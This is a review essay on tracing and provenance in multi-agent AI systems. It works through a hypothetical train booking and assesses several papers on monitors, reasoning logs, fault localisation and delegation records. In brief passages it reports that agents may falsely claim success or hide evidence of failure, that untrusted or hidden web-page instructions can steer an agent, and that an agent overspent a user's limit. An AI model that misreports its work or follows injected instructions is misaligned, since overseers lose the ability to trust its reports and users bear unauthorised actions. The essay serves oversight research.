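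In Mara's case, the two fingerprints would match, because the orchestrator left out the limit before sending and the purchase subagent received exactly what the orchestrator sent. The preview would be more useful if it was long enough to include the relevant part, because an investigator could compare it with Mara's request.

The tool can also cause faults on purpose. The developer writes a rule that selects, for example, messages from one agent to another in a particular phase. When a message matches, the tool can delay, drop or truncate it before sending. It can also delay or drop messages at the receiving end, make an agent's tool appear to be missing, or return a malformed model response. The affected operation keeps its usual span type, with extra attributes that identify the fault and the rule that triggered it. A developer can then compare normal and faulty runs span by span.

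To test the tool, Seyedghorban and colleagues used 30 programming tasks and ran each one five times under each condition. They tried it on a small demonstration system, in which a planner sends one message to a coder, and on ChatDev, a larger system whose agents discuss, write and test software. In one condition, they delayed the first model call of the planning phase by one second. In another, they delayed the planner's message to the coder by one second. They then measured "amplification", the extra running time divided by the delay $d$:

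$$A = \frac{T_{\text{faulty}} - T_{\text{normal}}}{d}$$

An amplification of 1 means that a one-second delay made the whole run one second longer.

| System | What they delayed | Mean amplification | Median amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Model call | 1.053 | 1.036 |
| Demonstration | Message between agents | 1.295 | 1.390 |
| ChatDev | Model call | 48.1 | 13.9 |
| ChatDev | Message between agents | 59.2 | 6.6 |

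In ChatDev, a one-second delay was followed by an average of 48 or 59 extra seconds, depending on the type of delay. The data don't clearly support Seyedghorban and colleagues' interpretation that a small disturbance spreads through many later steps. The means are much higher than the medians, so a few very slow runs probably account for much of the effect. Delaying a message also has the higher mean but the lower median, so which delay looks worse depends on the measure.

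Ordinary variation between runs could explain much of the difference. ChatDev makes many model calls, so even without a fault, two runs could differ by far more than a second. Seyedghorban and colleagues don't report how much the normal runs varied. The demonstration system has the same problem on a smaller scale. Its median run became 1.39 seconds slower with a one-second wait, even though only one model call follows the planner's message and there is no obvious reason the wait would slow that call.

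The experiment shows that the tool can produce comparable traces for both systems, but it doesn't test whether those traces help a developer find a fault. The tool does not yet compare two runs automatically. Seyedghorban and colleagues tested only delays and report no results for messages that are cut short, a fault closer to what happened to Mara's limit.

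## Can the record show what led an agent to act?

Suppose every program in Mara's booking emitted its spans, the queue kept the trace context and the operator recorded all messages in full. An investigator could then read what the purchase subagent received before it paid 340 euros, but might still not know why it chose that fare. A language model picks its next step based on its context, meaning all the text it receives in one call, and any part of that text can affect the choice. Here the context would include the developer's instructions, the orchestrator's message and the six fares.

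### Why call order doesn't show influence

In the trace of Mara's booking, no parent-child edge links the payment to the finished search that found the fares. In a longer task, an agent may react to a web page it read fifty steps earlier, with nothing in the tree connecting the two steps.

The order of steps can also suggest an influence that never existed. *From Agent Traces to Trust* therefore does not treat succession in time as a relation between steps. Each step has a timestamp, but the graph connects two steps only through an explicit relation. The survey also distinguishes influence from justification. If the timetable service had marked the 340-euro fare "most popular", the label might have changed the subagent's choice without being a good reason for it.

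*GRADE* (2026), a graph format for agents' runs, expresses the difference between calls and influence formally:

$$E_X = f_{\text{exec}}(T), \qquad f_{\text{rec}}(R(T)) \subseteq E_D$$

$T$ is the trace. $E_X$ contains the execution links, such as an agent making a tool call or handing over to the next step, which a program can read directly from the trace. $E_D$ contains the dependencies, where a step relied on something that an earlier step produced or held. A program can recover dependencies from $R(T)$, the recorded reads and writes, but the subset sign means that $E_D$ may also include dependencies that left no such record. Each dependency therefore has a label for its source, either "observed", "declared" or "inferred". A recorded read of a fare file would give an observed dependency. If the purchase subagent only stated that it had compared the fares, the dependency would be declared,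 and if another program concluded this from the text, it would be inferred.

None of these labels fits the mistake in Mara's booking, because an omitted limit has no span, timestamp or read event.

### PROV-AGENT and the metal printer

W3C's PROV can express what an activity used and produced, but it has no standard types for a prompt or a call to a model. Renan Souza of Oak Ridge National Laboratory and colleagues added them in *PROV-AGENT*. These are its main types, with examples from the Lyon booking:

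| Type | Kind in PROV | What it represents | Lyon example |
|---|---|---|---|
| `AIAgent` | Agent | An AI agent | The purchase subagent |
| `AgentTool` | Activity | One execution of a tool | The payment |
| `AIModelInvocation` | Activity | One call to a model | The call that chose the fare |
| `AIModel` | Entity | The model, with its provider and settings | The subagent's language model |
| `Prompt` | Entity | What the model received | The instructions, message and fares |
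| `ResponseData` | Entity | What the model returned | The request to pay 340 euros |
| `Task` | Activity | A step in the workflow | The queue's rerun of the job |
| `DomainData` | Entity | Data that the work is about | The ticket |

A model invocation uses a prompt and a model to generate a response, which the graph attributes to the agent. A `wasInformedBy` link connects the tool execution to the model invocation that informed it. Other types record where a task ran and how much computing power it needed. Because the graph includes both ordinary tasks and agents' actions, an investigator can trace a result back through both.

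Souza and colleagues built the capture system on Flowcept, an open-source program that collects provenance while a workflow runs. When an MCP server starts, the system creates a record for the agent. The developer adds a marker line above each tool's function, which makes Flowcept record the tool's inputs and outputs and link them to the agent. The developer also adds a wrapper around the language model to record each prompt and response, along with the model's name, provider and settings. Flowcept merges everything into one database, which users can query in ordinary language. This first version supports only language models and records only an agent's name and identifier.

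In the sample code, the tool calls the model, so the link between them is easy to record. In Mara's booking, the subagent's model runs first and generates the payment request. PROV-AGENT's `wasInformedBy` link can also represent this order, but the developer might have to do more to record it.

The demonstration uses a workflow for printing metal parts at Oak Ridge. Sensors collect data on each layer as the printer builds it. A physics model simulates how different control decisions would affect the next layers, and another program scores the options. An agent then sends the scores, its earlier decisions and any guidance from the user to GPT-4o, which picks an option. Because each decision becomes an input to the next, a wrong answer on one layer can affect the rest of the part.

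Souza and colleagues describe five questions that a user could put to the resulting graph:

1. Which inputs does a decision go back to, as far as the first sensor data?
2. What did the agent decide for layer 2, from which scores, and with what reasoning?
3. What prompt and response were behind a surprising decision?
4. How did a decision influence later steps?
5. Where did faulty data come from, and where did it spread?

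The third question would help most with Mara's refund. A database query about the 340-euro payment would return a prompt without a price limit, so the investigator would know that the purchase subagent was never given one.

The answers to the fourth question are weaker than they sound. Each decision feeds into the next, so following the links forward from layer 2 leads to every later layer, and a print can have thousands of layers. The graph shows that the decision for layer 2 was an input for layer 3, but not that a different decision for layer 2 would have changed anything. For the second question, the "reasoning" is whatever the model wrote in its response.

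This was a demonstration, and Souza and colleagues call their evaluation preliminary. The live connection between the sensors and the simulation was still under development, so they ran the queries on a workflow that imitated the planned one. They didn't measure how long the queries took or whether users found errors faster. The example for the third question starts after somebody has noticed the agent's decision was wrong.

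PROV-AGENT allows several agents in the same graph, but the paper's description of the model never mentions `actedOnBehalfOf` or delegation between agents. The orchestrator and the purchase subagent would be linked through data, because the response of one became part of the other's prompt. The model attaches people and organizations to a "campaign", a type for the overall structure of the work. Mara would therefore be linked to the campaign that included her booking, but not directly to the payment. Since PROV-AGENT extends PROV, a developer could add `actedOnBehalfOf`, but it would have the same weaknesses as it does in PROV.

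### Recording everything an agent could have seen

Other systems record dependencies between individual messages and tool results. Surapani and colleagues describe one, the Provenance-Centric Agentic System, which builds a graph of causes as each step executes. An operator could ask what caused an action and rerun selected steps. Their short description doesn't explain how the system would identify which part of the context caused a model's choice.

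Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, make a more modest claim for their own graph. They built FORGE, a monitor that checks agents' actions against rules, and its edges mean only that one event may have influenced another. Three kinds of order produce these edges:

- Events from the same component follow each other in the order in which it produced them.
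- A message comes before anything its recipient produces after receiving it.
- A tool call comes before its result, and the result comes before any event that uses it.

When a model writes a message, FORGE adds an edge from every message in the history that the model received. It treats the model as a black box and doesn't try to work out which of them mattered. Here is a simplified version of that graph for Mara's booking, assuming the queue kept the subagent's history:

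```
event                                                  direct predecessors
m1  Mara: a train to Lyon, at most 200 euros           none
m2  orchestrator to search-agent, with the limit       m1
t1  timetable result: six fares                        m2
m3  search-agent to orchestrator: the fares            m2, t1
m4  orchestrator to purchase-agent, without the limit  m1, m2, m3
m5  purchase-agent: pay 340 euros                      m4
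```

An investigator can now trace the payment back to the timetable result, even though the search span had ended. The graph also leaves out irrelevant events that a search by time would include. If Idris had sent a request at 09:02:30 that never reached either subagent, the request would come before the payment but have no path to it.

However, following the edges back from `m5` leads to every other event in the list, including `m1` and `m2`, which both contain the 200-euro limit. The graph therefore implies that the limit may have influenced the payment, even though the orchestrator had removed it before the purchase subagent saw anything. Extra edges are acceptable in Palumbo and colleagues' monitor because they make it stricter, whereas a missing edge could let a forbidden action through. For someone investigating a finished booking, the direct predecessors are more useful because they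 show that `m4` was the only message the subagent had, apart from the developer's instructions.

With long histories, such a graph soon connects nearly everything. *HANSARD* (2026), a proposed architecture for investigating incidents with agents, warns that every token in a shared context is potentially a cause of every later action. It would divide the context into blocks by source and then remove unlikely links in stages, starting with blocks that share little wording or meaning with the action. But this overlap is only an estimate of influence. A payment to a railway for a ticket to Lyon closely resembles Mara's request, so the link between them might survive even though the subagent never saw the request.

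A stricter method links an earlier output to a later tool call only when the call repeats something distinctive from that output. *When Does Execution Provenance Help Agent Memory Retrieval?* (2026) does this for web addresses, full file paths, file names, hashes and UUIDs (long identifiers that are practically unique), and only if the match is unique. If each fare had a UUID and the payment call included it, a program could connect the payment to the list of fares, but the price alone wouldn't be enough. This method also can't detect an omitted limit, because there is no value to match.

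Operating systems can record which programs read and wrote which files, but these records don't show what led an agent to act. *ExecWeave* (2026) points out that a subagent may run in the same process as its parent, and two agents may issue commands through the same program. The model often runs on another company's servers, where the local operating system can't observe it.

Nobody knows how accurate many of these links are. *AgentTrails* (2026), which rebuilds dependency graphs from ordinary logs after a run, describes itself as preliminary and notes that there are no benchmarks with known correct answers for provenance quality. If two methods produced different graphs of Mara's booking, which could happen, an investigator would have no established error rates to help choose between them.

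### Logging an agent's reasoning

Many models write out some reasoning before they answer, and an investigator might hope to find the cause of an agent's action there. In *AgentTrace*, AlSayyad, Huang and Pal (2026) propose storing this reasoning alongside the agent's operations. Their Python package produces operational records of the agent's own functions, cognitive records of prompts, responses and reasoning, and contextual records of calls to outside services such as databases and websites.

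The package puts a wrapper around each public function of the agent. The wrapper logs when the function starts and when it finishes or fails. If the returned text contains a marked passage of reasoning, or a field with a name such as "plan" or "reflection", the package saves that part separately. OpenTelemetry's automatic instrumentation supplies the contextual records. For the purchase subagent, part of the log might look like this:

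```
operational  choose_fare started
cognitive    "The 12:04 is the fastest direct train, so I will book it."
operational  choose_fare completed
operational  pay started
contextual   request to payment service, 340.00 EUR
operational  pay completed
```

The package that AlSayyad and colleagues describe links reasoning to operations by nesting spans and passing identifiers along. They call this link causal, but their schema defines causality as "temporal fidelity", so the log again establishes only call order, with the reasoning before the payment in the same trace. They also report no experiments, so they have no measurements to support their claim that the package slows agents down only slightly.

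The sentence about the fastest train might be true, but the model generated it in the same way as the rest of its output. If the 340-euro fare was listed first and the subagent tends to pick the first option, it could still write a plausible sentence about speed, and the log would not show that the list's order affected the choice.

Text that agents are supposed to disregard can also affect them. *HANSARD* notes that content marked as untrusted still measurably influences agents, so an agent's statement that "I ignored the advertisement" would not prove that the advertisement had no effect. Agents may also deceive deliberately. Steinder and Franke (2026), in *Towards an Agent Operating System*, warn that sufficiently capable agents under pressure may falsely report success or hide evidence of failure.

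*From Agent Traces to Trust* would accept an agent's account of its reasons if the record labels it as declared and someone checks it by replay or human annotation. That seems right, because the account can still suggest what to check. If the purchase subagent had written "no budget given, so I will take the fastest train", an investigator would know to look for a budget in the earlier messages. But to write that, the subagent would have had to notice that a budget was missing, and it had no particular reason to expect one.

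### How well can programs find the fault in a trace?

Traces of multi-agent systems are often too long for a person to read closely, so developers may want a language model to find the fault. In *When Agentic Executions Fail*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this on traces with a median length of about 108,000 tokens. They say most earlier research looked for the agent or step whose reasoning had gone wrong. They instead caused faults from outside the agents, so they knew the right answer for every trace.

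The experiment used five applications, including one that writes database queries and one that helps with recruitment. In each, three to five agents communicated over A2A and called tools over MCP. The ten types of fault included a tool that returned an error, a delay of about 15 seconds, a task sent to the wrong agent, an altered tool response and a guardrail that approved a request it should have blocked. Each application ran on five inputs, once with each type of fault and once without any, which produced 275 traces.

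Zhang and colleagues removed all signs of their interference and gave the traces to five language models, without examples or special training. Each model had to rank the likely faults, with "no fault" as an eleventh option, and cite the spans responsible. Guessing at random would be right about 9 percent of the time. These are the results for a compact version of the traces, with one line per span:

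| Model | Fault type, first guess | Fault type, top three | Component, first guess | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.6% | 24.0% | 23% | 8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 13.6% | 31.2% | 20% | 9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 19.2% | 28.0% | 27% | 16% |
| Qwen3-14B | 17.2% | 35.2% | 27% | 15% |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 24.8% | 34.0% | 31% | 22% |

Full traces didn't help. DeepSeek-v4-pro's first guess was right 21.6 percent of the time on these, at more than eight times the cost.

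The models did best when the trace contained an explicit error. DeepSeek-v4-pro had the right fault among its top three in 85 of the 250 faulty traces, and 47 of those 85 were failed tools or timeouts between agents. When the fault was an agent calling a tool repeatedly, it named the fault in only 2 of 25 traces, although every one of these traces contained at least three identical calls and the compact version showed the number of repeats. A simple program that counted repeated calls would have flagged all 25, though it might also have flagged ordinary retries. Zhang and colleagues left such programs for future work. The low scores are therefore partly due to the models, which missed evidence that was in the traces.

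In other cases, the trace alone probably wasn't enough. DeepSeek-v4-pro found only 1 of 25 bypassed guardrails, because a false "pass" looks just like a genuine one to a reader who doesn't know what the guardrail should have blocked. Adding a fault-free trace of the same input didn't help because, according to Zhang and colleagues, the input was harmless and the guardrail had passed it in that run too. But they also describe the fault as approval of a forbidden request, which is hard to reconcile with a harmless input, so it isn't clear how many of these traces contained a violation to find.

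Given a fault-free trace for comparison, Qwen3-14B included the correct fault in its top three guesses 55 percentage points more often for oversized responses and 35 points more often for slow tools. Its overall score rose by 10.7 points. But the comparison made the models slightly worse at recognizing altered tool responses.

The benchmark is small, and it didn't include any models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so other models might do better. It also tests a different skill from the one Mara's case requires, because none of the ten faults is an instruction that an agent left out of a message. A model reading her trace might well point to the payment timeout, which is the only explicit error, and overlook the orchestrator's message. If the operator had a trace of another booking in which the orchestrator did pass the limit on, the omission would be easier to spot.

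### Replaying the run with one change

To test whether the missing limit caused the expensive purchase, an investigator can restore the booking to its state just before the orchestrator messaged the purchase subagent, add "at most 200 euros" to the message and let the run continue. If the subagent now picks a cheaper fare, the omission probably mattered.

One replay wouldn't settle it. Debugging an ordinary program depends on the same input producing the same failure, but an agent can behave differently each time, as Steinder and Franke emphasize. Zhang and colleagues saw this with DeepSeek-v4-pro, which they used through the company's online service. Even with its randomness setting at zero, a second run gave a different first guess for 48 percent of the traces. The investigator therefore has to replay both versions many times and compare how often the subagent overspends:

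$$\Delta = P(\text{price} > 200 \mid \text{original message}) - P(\text{price} > 200 \mid \text{message with limit})$$

Suppose the subagent overspends in 15 of 20 replays with the original message and in 1 of 20 when the message includes the limit. Then $\Delta$ is about 0.75 − 0.05 = 0.70, which is strong evidence that the omission made overspending more likely. If it overspends in 15 of 20 replays with both messages, the investigator should look for another cause. The same method could test the subagent's stated reason, for example by changing the order of the fares while leaving the trains the same.

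Replaying requires more than a trace normally contains. *From Agent Loops to Deterministic Graphs* (2026) argues that a system should be able to restore a step's exact intermediate state and determine which later work a change makes invalid. In Mara's booking, a change to the orchestrator's second message would leave the search results valid, but the payment attempts, the queued job and the ticket would have to be redone. The investigator would also need the same model version and that morning's fares. The payment service would have to be simulated, because every replay would otherwise buy another ticket.

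According to Zhang and colleagues, the AgenTracer system already uses this approach, replaying runs with changes to find the agents and steps responsible for failures. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026), a position paper, argues that nobody can assign responsibility properly without provenance that allows such interventions, and that no current agent framework produces it. But frameworks do have some of the necessary parts. OpenAI's Agents SDK, for example, can save the state of a run and resume it after an approval.

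Changing one thing at a time can also miss a cause. Suppose the orchestrator had written "take the fastest train" and the timetable service had marked that train as recommended. Either might have been enough to make the subagent choose it. If so, removing either one alone would not change the subagent's choice, and the investigator could wrongly conclude that neither mattered.

Omissions are the hardest to test, because the investigator has to decide what to add. A program can remove or alter each message in a recorded run in turn, but it can't try every sentence that an agent might have left out. In Mara's case the missing words are in her original request, so a program could find them by looking for instructions that didn't reach the purchase subagent. If nobody had kept the request, the investigator would have no reason to try a limit of 200 euros rather than any other.

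## Can delegation be worked out from an execution trace?

To replay Mara's booking with her limit restored, an investigator must already know that the 340-euro payment belonged to her request. Mishra and Sharad argue that no analysis of standard traces and audit logs can establish this in general. Their paper contains a proof, a record format that adds the missing information, and an experiment that measures how poorly guessing performs without it.

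### Six events, two explanations

Suppose Mara gives the orchestrator two tasks on the same morning. One is her own train to Lyon, for at most 200 euros. The other is the same journey for a visiting client, for at most 400 euros. The queue drops the trace context, and the trace store receives six events, all with Mara's name:

```
event  trace  action
e1     T1     search fares to Lyon
e2     T2     search fares to Lyon
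e3     T3     pay 180 EUR
e4     T4     pay 340 EUR
e5     T3     issue ticket
e6     T4     issue ticket
```

The traces connect each payment to a ticket, but not to a task. At least two explanations fit:

| Explanation | Mara's own trip (limit 200) | The client's trip (limit 400) | Did a payment exceed its limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | e1, e3, e5 | e2, e4, e6 | No |
| B | e1, e4, e6 | e2, e3, e5 | Yes, by 140 euros |

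Mishra and Sharad give a similar example from office work. Within a short time, one agent reads two documents, searches a Slack channel, posts a draft summary there and writes a report, and each action gets its own trace. Grouping the actions by time gives one task, grouping by tool gives two, and grouping by trace gives five. The record gives no basis for choosing among these answers.

### The proof, and how much it shows

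In Mishra and Sharad's notation, $E$ is the set of events, $R_{\text{causal}}$ contains the causal links between them, such as parent-child links, and $\text{attr}$ gives each event's attributes, such as the actor, action, outcome and time. $D$ is the set of delegations. The relation $R_{\text{auth}}$ pairs each delegation with the events that ran under it. They describe standard telemetry as a function that keeps the first three and discards the rest:

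$$F \colon\; (E, R_{\text{causal}}, \text{attr}, D, R_{\text{auth}}) \;\longmapsto\; (E, R_{\text{causal}}, \text{attr})$$

The proof then takes five steps:

1. Take at least two events, with their links and attributes fixed, and two delegations, $d_1$ and $d_2$.
2. Choose some of the events, but not all, and call them $S$. Assign $S$ to $d_1$ and the other events to $d_2$.
3. Choose a different selection, $S'$, and assign the events in the same way. This gives a different $R_{\text{auth}}$.
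4. Apply $F$ to both. The results are identical, because $F$ discards $R_{\text{auth}}$.
5. Anyone who has only the result therefore can't tell which assignment was the true one.

In Mara's case, $S$ is {e1, e3, e5} and $S'$ is {e1, e4, e6}.

The proof is valid, but with only two events it shows less than it seems to, because the only possible selections are {e1} and {e2}. Exchanging them swaps the names of the delegations without changing which events belong together. With three or more events, the groups themselves can differ.

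The argument depends almost entirely on step 4, which follows directly from the assumption that no attribute encodes the delegation. The proposition is therefore more a precise statement of what standard traces leave out than a discovery about traces. If a developer adds a delegation identifier to every span, the assumption is false and the conclusion no longer holds.

The proof also treats every assignment as possible without asking how likely each one is. In practice, attributes often carry hints. A passenger's name on the ticket would settle Mara's case, and if she had only one task open that day, there would be little to settle. An investigator could compare the two explanations with Bayes' rule:

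$$\frac{P(A \mid \text{events})}{P(B \mid \text{events})} = \frac{P(\text{events} \mid A)}{P(\text{events} \mid B)} \times \frac{P(A)}{P(B)}$$

The proposition doesn't imply that this ratio is close to 1. If the purchase subagent nearly always keeps to its limits, explanation A is far more likely. But an investigator who reasons this way has assumed that the subagent kept to its limits, which is what the investigation was meant to find out. An auditor who routinely used this method would explain away the violations they were looking for.

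A good guess may be enough for a developer who wants to fix the queue, but it is less suitable for deciding who pays for a ticket. *ExecWeave*, which matches agents' commands to processes observed in the operating system, argues that a false attribution can do more damage than an explicit "unknown", because it can blame one agent for what another did. It therefore makes no match if more than one process fits.

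Even that rule can fail. In tests designed to provoke mistakes, *ExecWeave* correctly made no match when several candidates were visible, but when evidence was missing, it sometimes found only one candidate where there had been more. The same could happen with delegations. If the client's trip was never recorded, Mara's own request would be the only one that fits the 340-euro payment, and the match would look certain.

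### Why delegations cut across traces

Mishra and Sharad define a measure of how badly traces and delegations fit together. Let $C(e)$ be the connected group of events that contains $e$, such as its trace. For a delegation $d$, they collect all the groups it reaches:

$$\text{Comp}(d) = \{\, C(e) \mid (d, e) \in R_{\text{auth}} \,\}$$

If this set has more than one member, the delegation spans causally unconnected groups. In the original Lyon case, the set has two members because the failed payment is in trace `7c1e` and the purchase is in `19d4`.

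The opposite mismatch occurs when one trace contains several delegations. If the queue pays for Mara's ticket and Idris's in a single run, the whole run belongs to one trace, although a different customer authorized each purchase. It also happens with only one customer, when Mara delegates the booking to the orchestrator and the orchestrator delegates the purchase to a subagent, all within one connected trace.

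Tracing follows calls, which end when the program returns or aborts, whereas a permission lasts until someone uses it up or withdraws it, or until it expires. A call and a permission can end together in a short task within one program, but retries, parallel work and handoffs make them end at different times.

If the record contains both kinds of identifier, an investigator can search for the mismatch directly. One of Mishra and Sharad's queries finds every event under a delegation that doesn't descend causally from the event that issued the delegation. For Mara's request, it would return the 10:03 payment, whose trace begins at the queue. The result would show which actions an ordinary trace search misses, but it wouldn't by itself make the payment a violation.

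Session identifiers may be easier to use because many systems already have them, but they can't separate requests made in the same conversation. If Mara asked for both Lyon tickets in one conversation, all six events would have the same conversation identifier under OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*. The identifier couldn't separate a train request from a hotel request in the same conversation either.

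Systems can also have more than one session at a time. The web publishing system Drupal has separate threads for an assistant and for the agents it coordinates, and both can apply to the same model call. Drupal's *Standardize thread/caller correlation on AI OTel spans (map tags to gen_ai.conversation.id)* proposes that the assistant's thread take priority, with one conversation identifier per span. This rule is sensible for grouping messages, but its choice of session doesn't depend on which permission an action relied on.

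Mishra and Sharad add that retries and groups of agents can split a single delegation into several sessions with no parent-child relation between them. They therefore reject session or task identifiers as a substitute, although they did not test such identifiers alone in their experiment.

### The Common Information Model

Their alternative is the Common Information Model (CIM), a format for events that records the delegation when an action happens instead of inferring it later. Each event describes one action involving a tool and has seven required fields: the time, an event identifier, a delegation identifier, the human principal, the agent, the tool and the type of action. Trace identifiers are optional. Here are the main fields for Mara's original booking, with `del_1` as her delegation to the orchestrator:

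```
time      trace  delegation  parent  agent           tool       action
09:02:20  7c1e   del_2       del_1   search-agent    timetable  search
09:03:20  7c1e   del_3       del_1   purchase-agent  payment    invoke, failure
10:03:22  19d4   del_3       del_1   purchase-agent  payment    invoke, success
10:03:24  19d4   del_3       del_1   purchase-agent  ticketing  invoke, success
```

A search for `del_1` and its descendants returns all four events, despite the broken trace. The parent field links delegations, whereas PROV's `actedOnBehalfOf` links agents. Even when one orchestrator serves both Mara and Idris, their purchases stay distinct because each leads back to a different delegation.

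A gateway between the agents and the tools writes these events. It issues or validates each delegation identifier and links it to an authenticated principal. It also translates each tool's operation names into a common vocabulary, such as "read", "share" and "invoke". It doesn't need to read prompts or the contents of calls. Labels that an agent supplies count only as hints.

CIM has five invariants, rules without which a search by delegation would give unreliable results:

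| Invariant | What it requires | What could go wrong in Mara's case without it |
|---|---|---|
| Delegation consistency | An identifier always stands for the same, stable authority. | If the company reused `del_3` for Idris, a search would return both customers' purchases. |
| Separation of authority and causality | Delegation and trace identifiers stay independent. | If the trace identifier also served as the delegation identifier, the retry would look like a new delegation. |
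| Lineage closure | Delegating work further preserves the link to the original delegation. | A search for Mara's request would miss the subagent's payment. |
| Cross-system normalization | The same kind of action and resource has the same name in every tool. | A search for payments would need separate rules for "pay", "charge" and "purchase". |
| Binding integrity, where the record serves as evidence | An identifier belongs to an authenticated principal and the session that issued it. | A faulty subagent could put Mara's identifier on Idris's ticket. |

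The gateway records a call that arrives without a delegation as "unbound/unknown" instead of leaving the field empty or omitting the event. If the queue had dropped Mara's delegation identifier, an operator could therefore raise an alarm about the 10:03 payment at once, but would still have to find out whether the subagent had acted on its own.

Someone also has to decide where one delegation ends and the next begins. Surapani and colleagues note that delegation in agent workflows is often implicit. The orchestrator may just write a message without formally granting anything. CIM lets several agents share one delegation identifier, so a developer could record the whole booking as `del_1`. The search for everything done under Mara's request would work just as well, but the record would no longer show a separate delegation from the orchestrator to the purchase subagent, where the limit disappeared.

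CIM also gives each event a single delegation identifier, so every event belongs to exactly one delegation, an arrangement Mishra and Sharad describe as a partition. A single payment call that covers both Mara's ticket and Idris's doesn't fit this arrangement. The gateway would have to split the call into two events or use a new delegation that stands for both, but the format would allow that new delegation only one parent.

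The larger gap is that CIM has no field for a scope, a price limit or an expiry, so the events alone show who delegated an action but not whether it was within the permission. In the example with two tasks, CIM would show whether the 340-euro payment was for Mara or the client, and an investigator could then look up the limit if somebody had stored it elsewhere.

Mishra and Sharad propose a partial check they call drift detection. A program records the kinds of tools, actions and resources used early in a delegation, then flags any new high-impact kind that appears without further approval. In their example, a user asks for a summary of quarterly sales. The agent reads the sales figures, then a table of employees' pay, and then shares a detailed breakdown in a large Slack channel. The check could flag the last steps. It could also flag a hotel that the purchase subagent booked without being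 asked. But the 340-euro payment would probably pass, because it is the same kind of action as the payment that failed an hour earlier.

A CIM record attributes an action to a delegation whether or not the principal wanted it. If the subagent followed hidden instructions on a web page and made a purchase, the purchase would still fall under Mara's delegation because the subagent used her authority. Mishra and Sharad deliberately exclude questions of intent, so a record used in a dispute can show that the subagent acted under Mara's delegation, but not that she approved the purchase.

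### Testing the model on synthetic workflows

The experiment asks how much of a delegation somebody could recover without CIM. Mishra and Sharad generated events for 10,000 simulated users and 100,000 agents. Between 10 and 40 percent of users had at least two delegations at once, and 60 to 80 percent of events had trace identifiers. They ran each of three workflows 3,000 times:

- In the first workflow, an agent reads from several tools in parallel and then combines the results.
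- In the second, agents start other agents and delegate work to them.
- In the third, an agent tries steps, fails, backtracks and tries again.

Mishra and Sharad compared three ways of grouping the events. Trace-only grouping uses the trace identifier, or a session or task identifier if there is none. Time-window grouping joins events that are close together, with a window of 5 seconds, 30 seconds or 2 minutes, whichever worked best. The hybrid method starts with traces and sessions and merges them by time, user, agent and tool. They consider the hybrid close to what security teams do now.

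Recall is the share of a delegation's events that a method found. The table gives the median and, in brackets, the 5th percentile, which shows how the method did on its worst cases.

| Method | Parallel reads | Agents delegating to agents | Retries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace only | 0.06 (0.03) | 1 (0.50) | 0.04 (0.03) |
| Time window | 1 (0.79) | 1 (1) | 1 (0.68) |
| Hybrid | 1 (1) | 1 (1) | 1 (1) |

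Trace-only grouping found 6 percent of a typical delegation's events in the parallel workflow and 4 percent in the one with retries. These figures mostly reflect how the generator divided the work. A typical delegation spanned 35 unconnected groups of events in the parallel workflow and 55 in the one with retries. If the groups were equal in size, each would contain about 3 percent of the events in the parallel workflow and 2 percent in the one with retries, so very low recall was almost guaranteed. Mara's booking has only two traces, and the experiment doesn't show which case is closer to a typical company's systems.

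In the workflow where agents delegate to each other, each delegation produced a single connected trace, and trace-only grouping had a median recall of 1. Mishra and Sharad call this a coincidence of the setup. But a system with good context propagation would produce the same pattern, so the result gives some support to repairing traces rather than adopting a new format.

CIM's recall is 1 in every workflow, but Mishra and Sharad say this holds by construction. The gateway records which delegation each event belongs to, and the experiment uses that record as the correct answer, so it doesn't test whether a real gateway would attach the right delegation to a call. The score also covers only calls that pass through the gateway, about 80 percent of calls in the simulation.

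The results for the hybrid are harder to interpret. Its recall is perfect even at the 5th percentile, which at first sight suggests that CIM is unnecessary. But recall doesn't penalize a method for including events that belong to somebody else. For that, one needs precision, the share of the events in a group that really belong to the delegation:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{|E^{*} \cap \hat{E}|}{|E^{*}|}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{|E^{*} \cap \hat{E}|}{|\hat{E}|}$$

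Here $E^{*}$ contains the delegation's true events and $\hat{E}$ contains the events the method found. If a method puts all six of Mara's events into one group, its recall is 1 for both tasks, but its precision is 0.5, and the investigator still doesn't know whose ticket cost 340 euros. Mishra and Sharad say the baselines merge overlapping delegations but don't report precision, so readers can't tell how often this happened.

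Mishra and Sharad report "ambiguity" instead of precision, defining it as the number of groupings consistent with the observed events. The hybrid's median ambiguity is 1,543 for parallel reads and 107,718 for agents that delegate to each other. Trace-only grouping has a median of 1, the best possible score, in all three workflows, even where it found only 4 percent of the events. But according to their proof, data without delegations should always allow more than one grouping, so the score must measure something narrower than its definition and can't replace precision.

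The paper's text also contradicts its results table. According to the text, trace-only grouping reached a median ambiguity of 10,856 when agents delegated to each other, and the hybrid's recall fell to 0.79 at the 5th percentile for parallel reads. In the table, both figures belong to the time-window method. Swapped columns can't explain this, because the text's recall figures for trace-only grouping match the table. If the table is right, the recall figures don't support the claim that the strongest baseline is unreliable in its worst cases.

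A separate, smaller test measured CIM's overhead with real tool calls, running each workflow 50 times and producing about 70,000 events. CIM added 247 bytes to a 341-byte event, an increase of 72 percent. The gateway added a delay of 0.01 milliseconds at the median and 0.29 milliseconds at the 95th percentile. The delay hardly matters next to a model call, but the extra storage might. At the top of the simulated range, with 2 million delegations a day and 500 events in each, CIM would add about 247 gigabytes a day before compression.

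Mishra and Sharad consider simpler searches the main benefit of CIM. They estimate that answering a typical question takes 6 to 14 operations, such as joining tables and matching identities, without CIM and 1 to 3 with it. The searches took about the same time to run either way. No analysts took part in estimating the effort, but a reduction is plausible because filtering by `del_1` is easier than matching a payment to a person, a time and a tool in three different logs.

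### Would a delegation attribute in the trace be enough?

The proof applies only to traces without a delegation attribute, so an engineer could accept it and still see no need for a new model. The obvious remedy is to add the attribute and make sure that every program passes it on. *ExecWeave* favours independent observation but concedes that developers can put almost any fact in a span if they instrument their software well enough.

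Kube Agentic Networking's *Observability in Agentic Networking* already proposes part of this. It recommends that programs send the delegating user's identifier as baggage and keep the same trace identifier for retries, even if the agent has changed the tool or its arguments. Gateways would emit a span for the rule that decided each permission check, including the default refusal when no rule allows a call. Mara's failed payment and her 340-euro purchase would then be in one trace, with her identifier and the result of the check.

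*SARC* would record more. Each action in its trace includes the combined authority of the whole chain of principals and agents at that moment, and the outcome of each constraint check. For the 340-euro payment, the entry might look like this:

```
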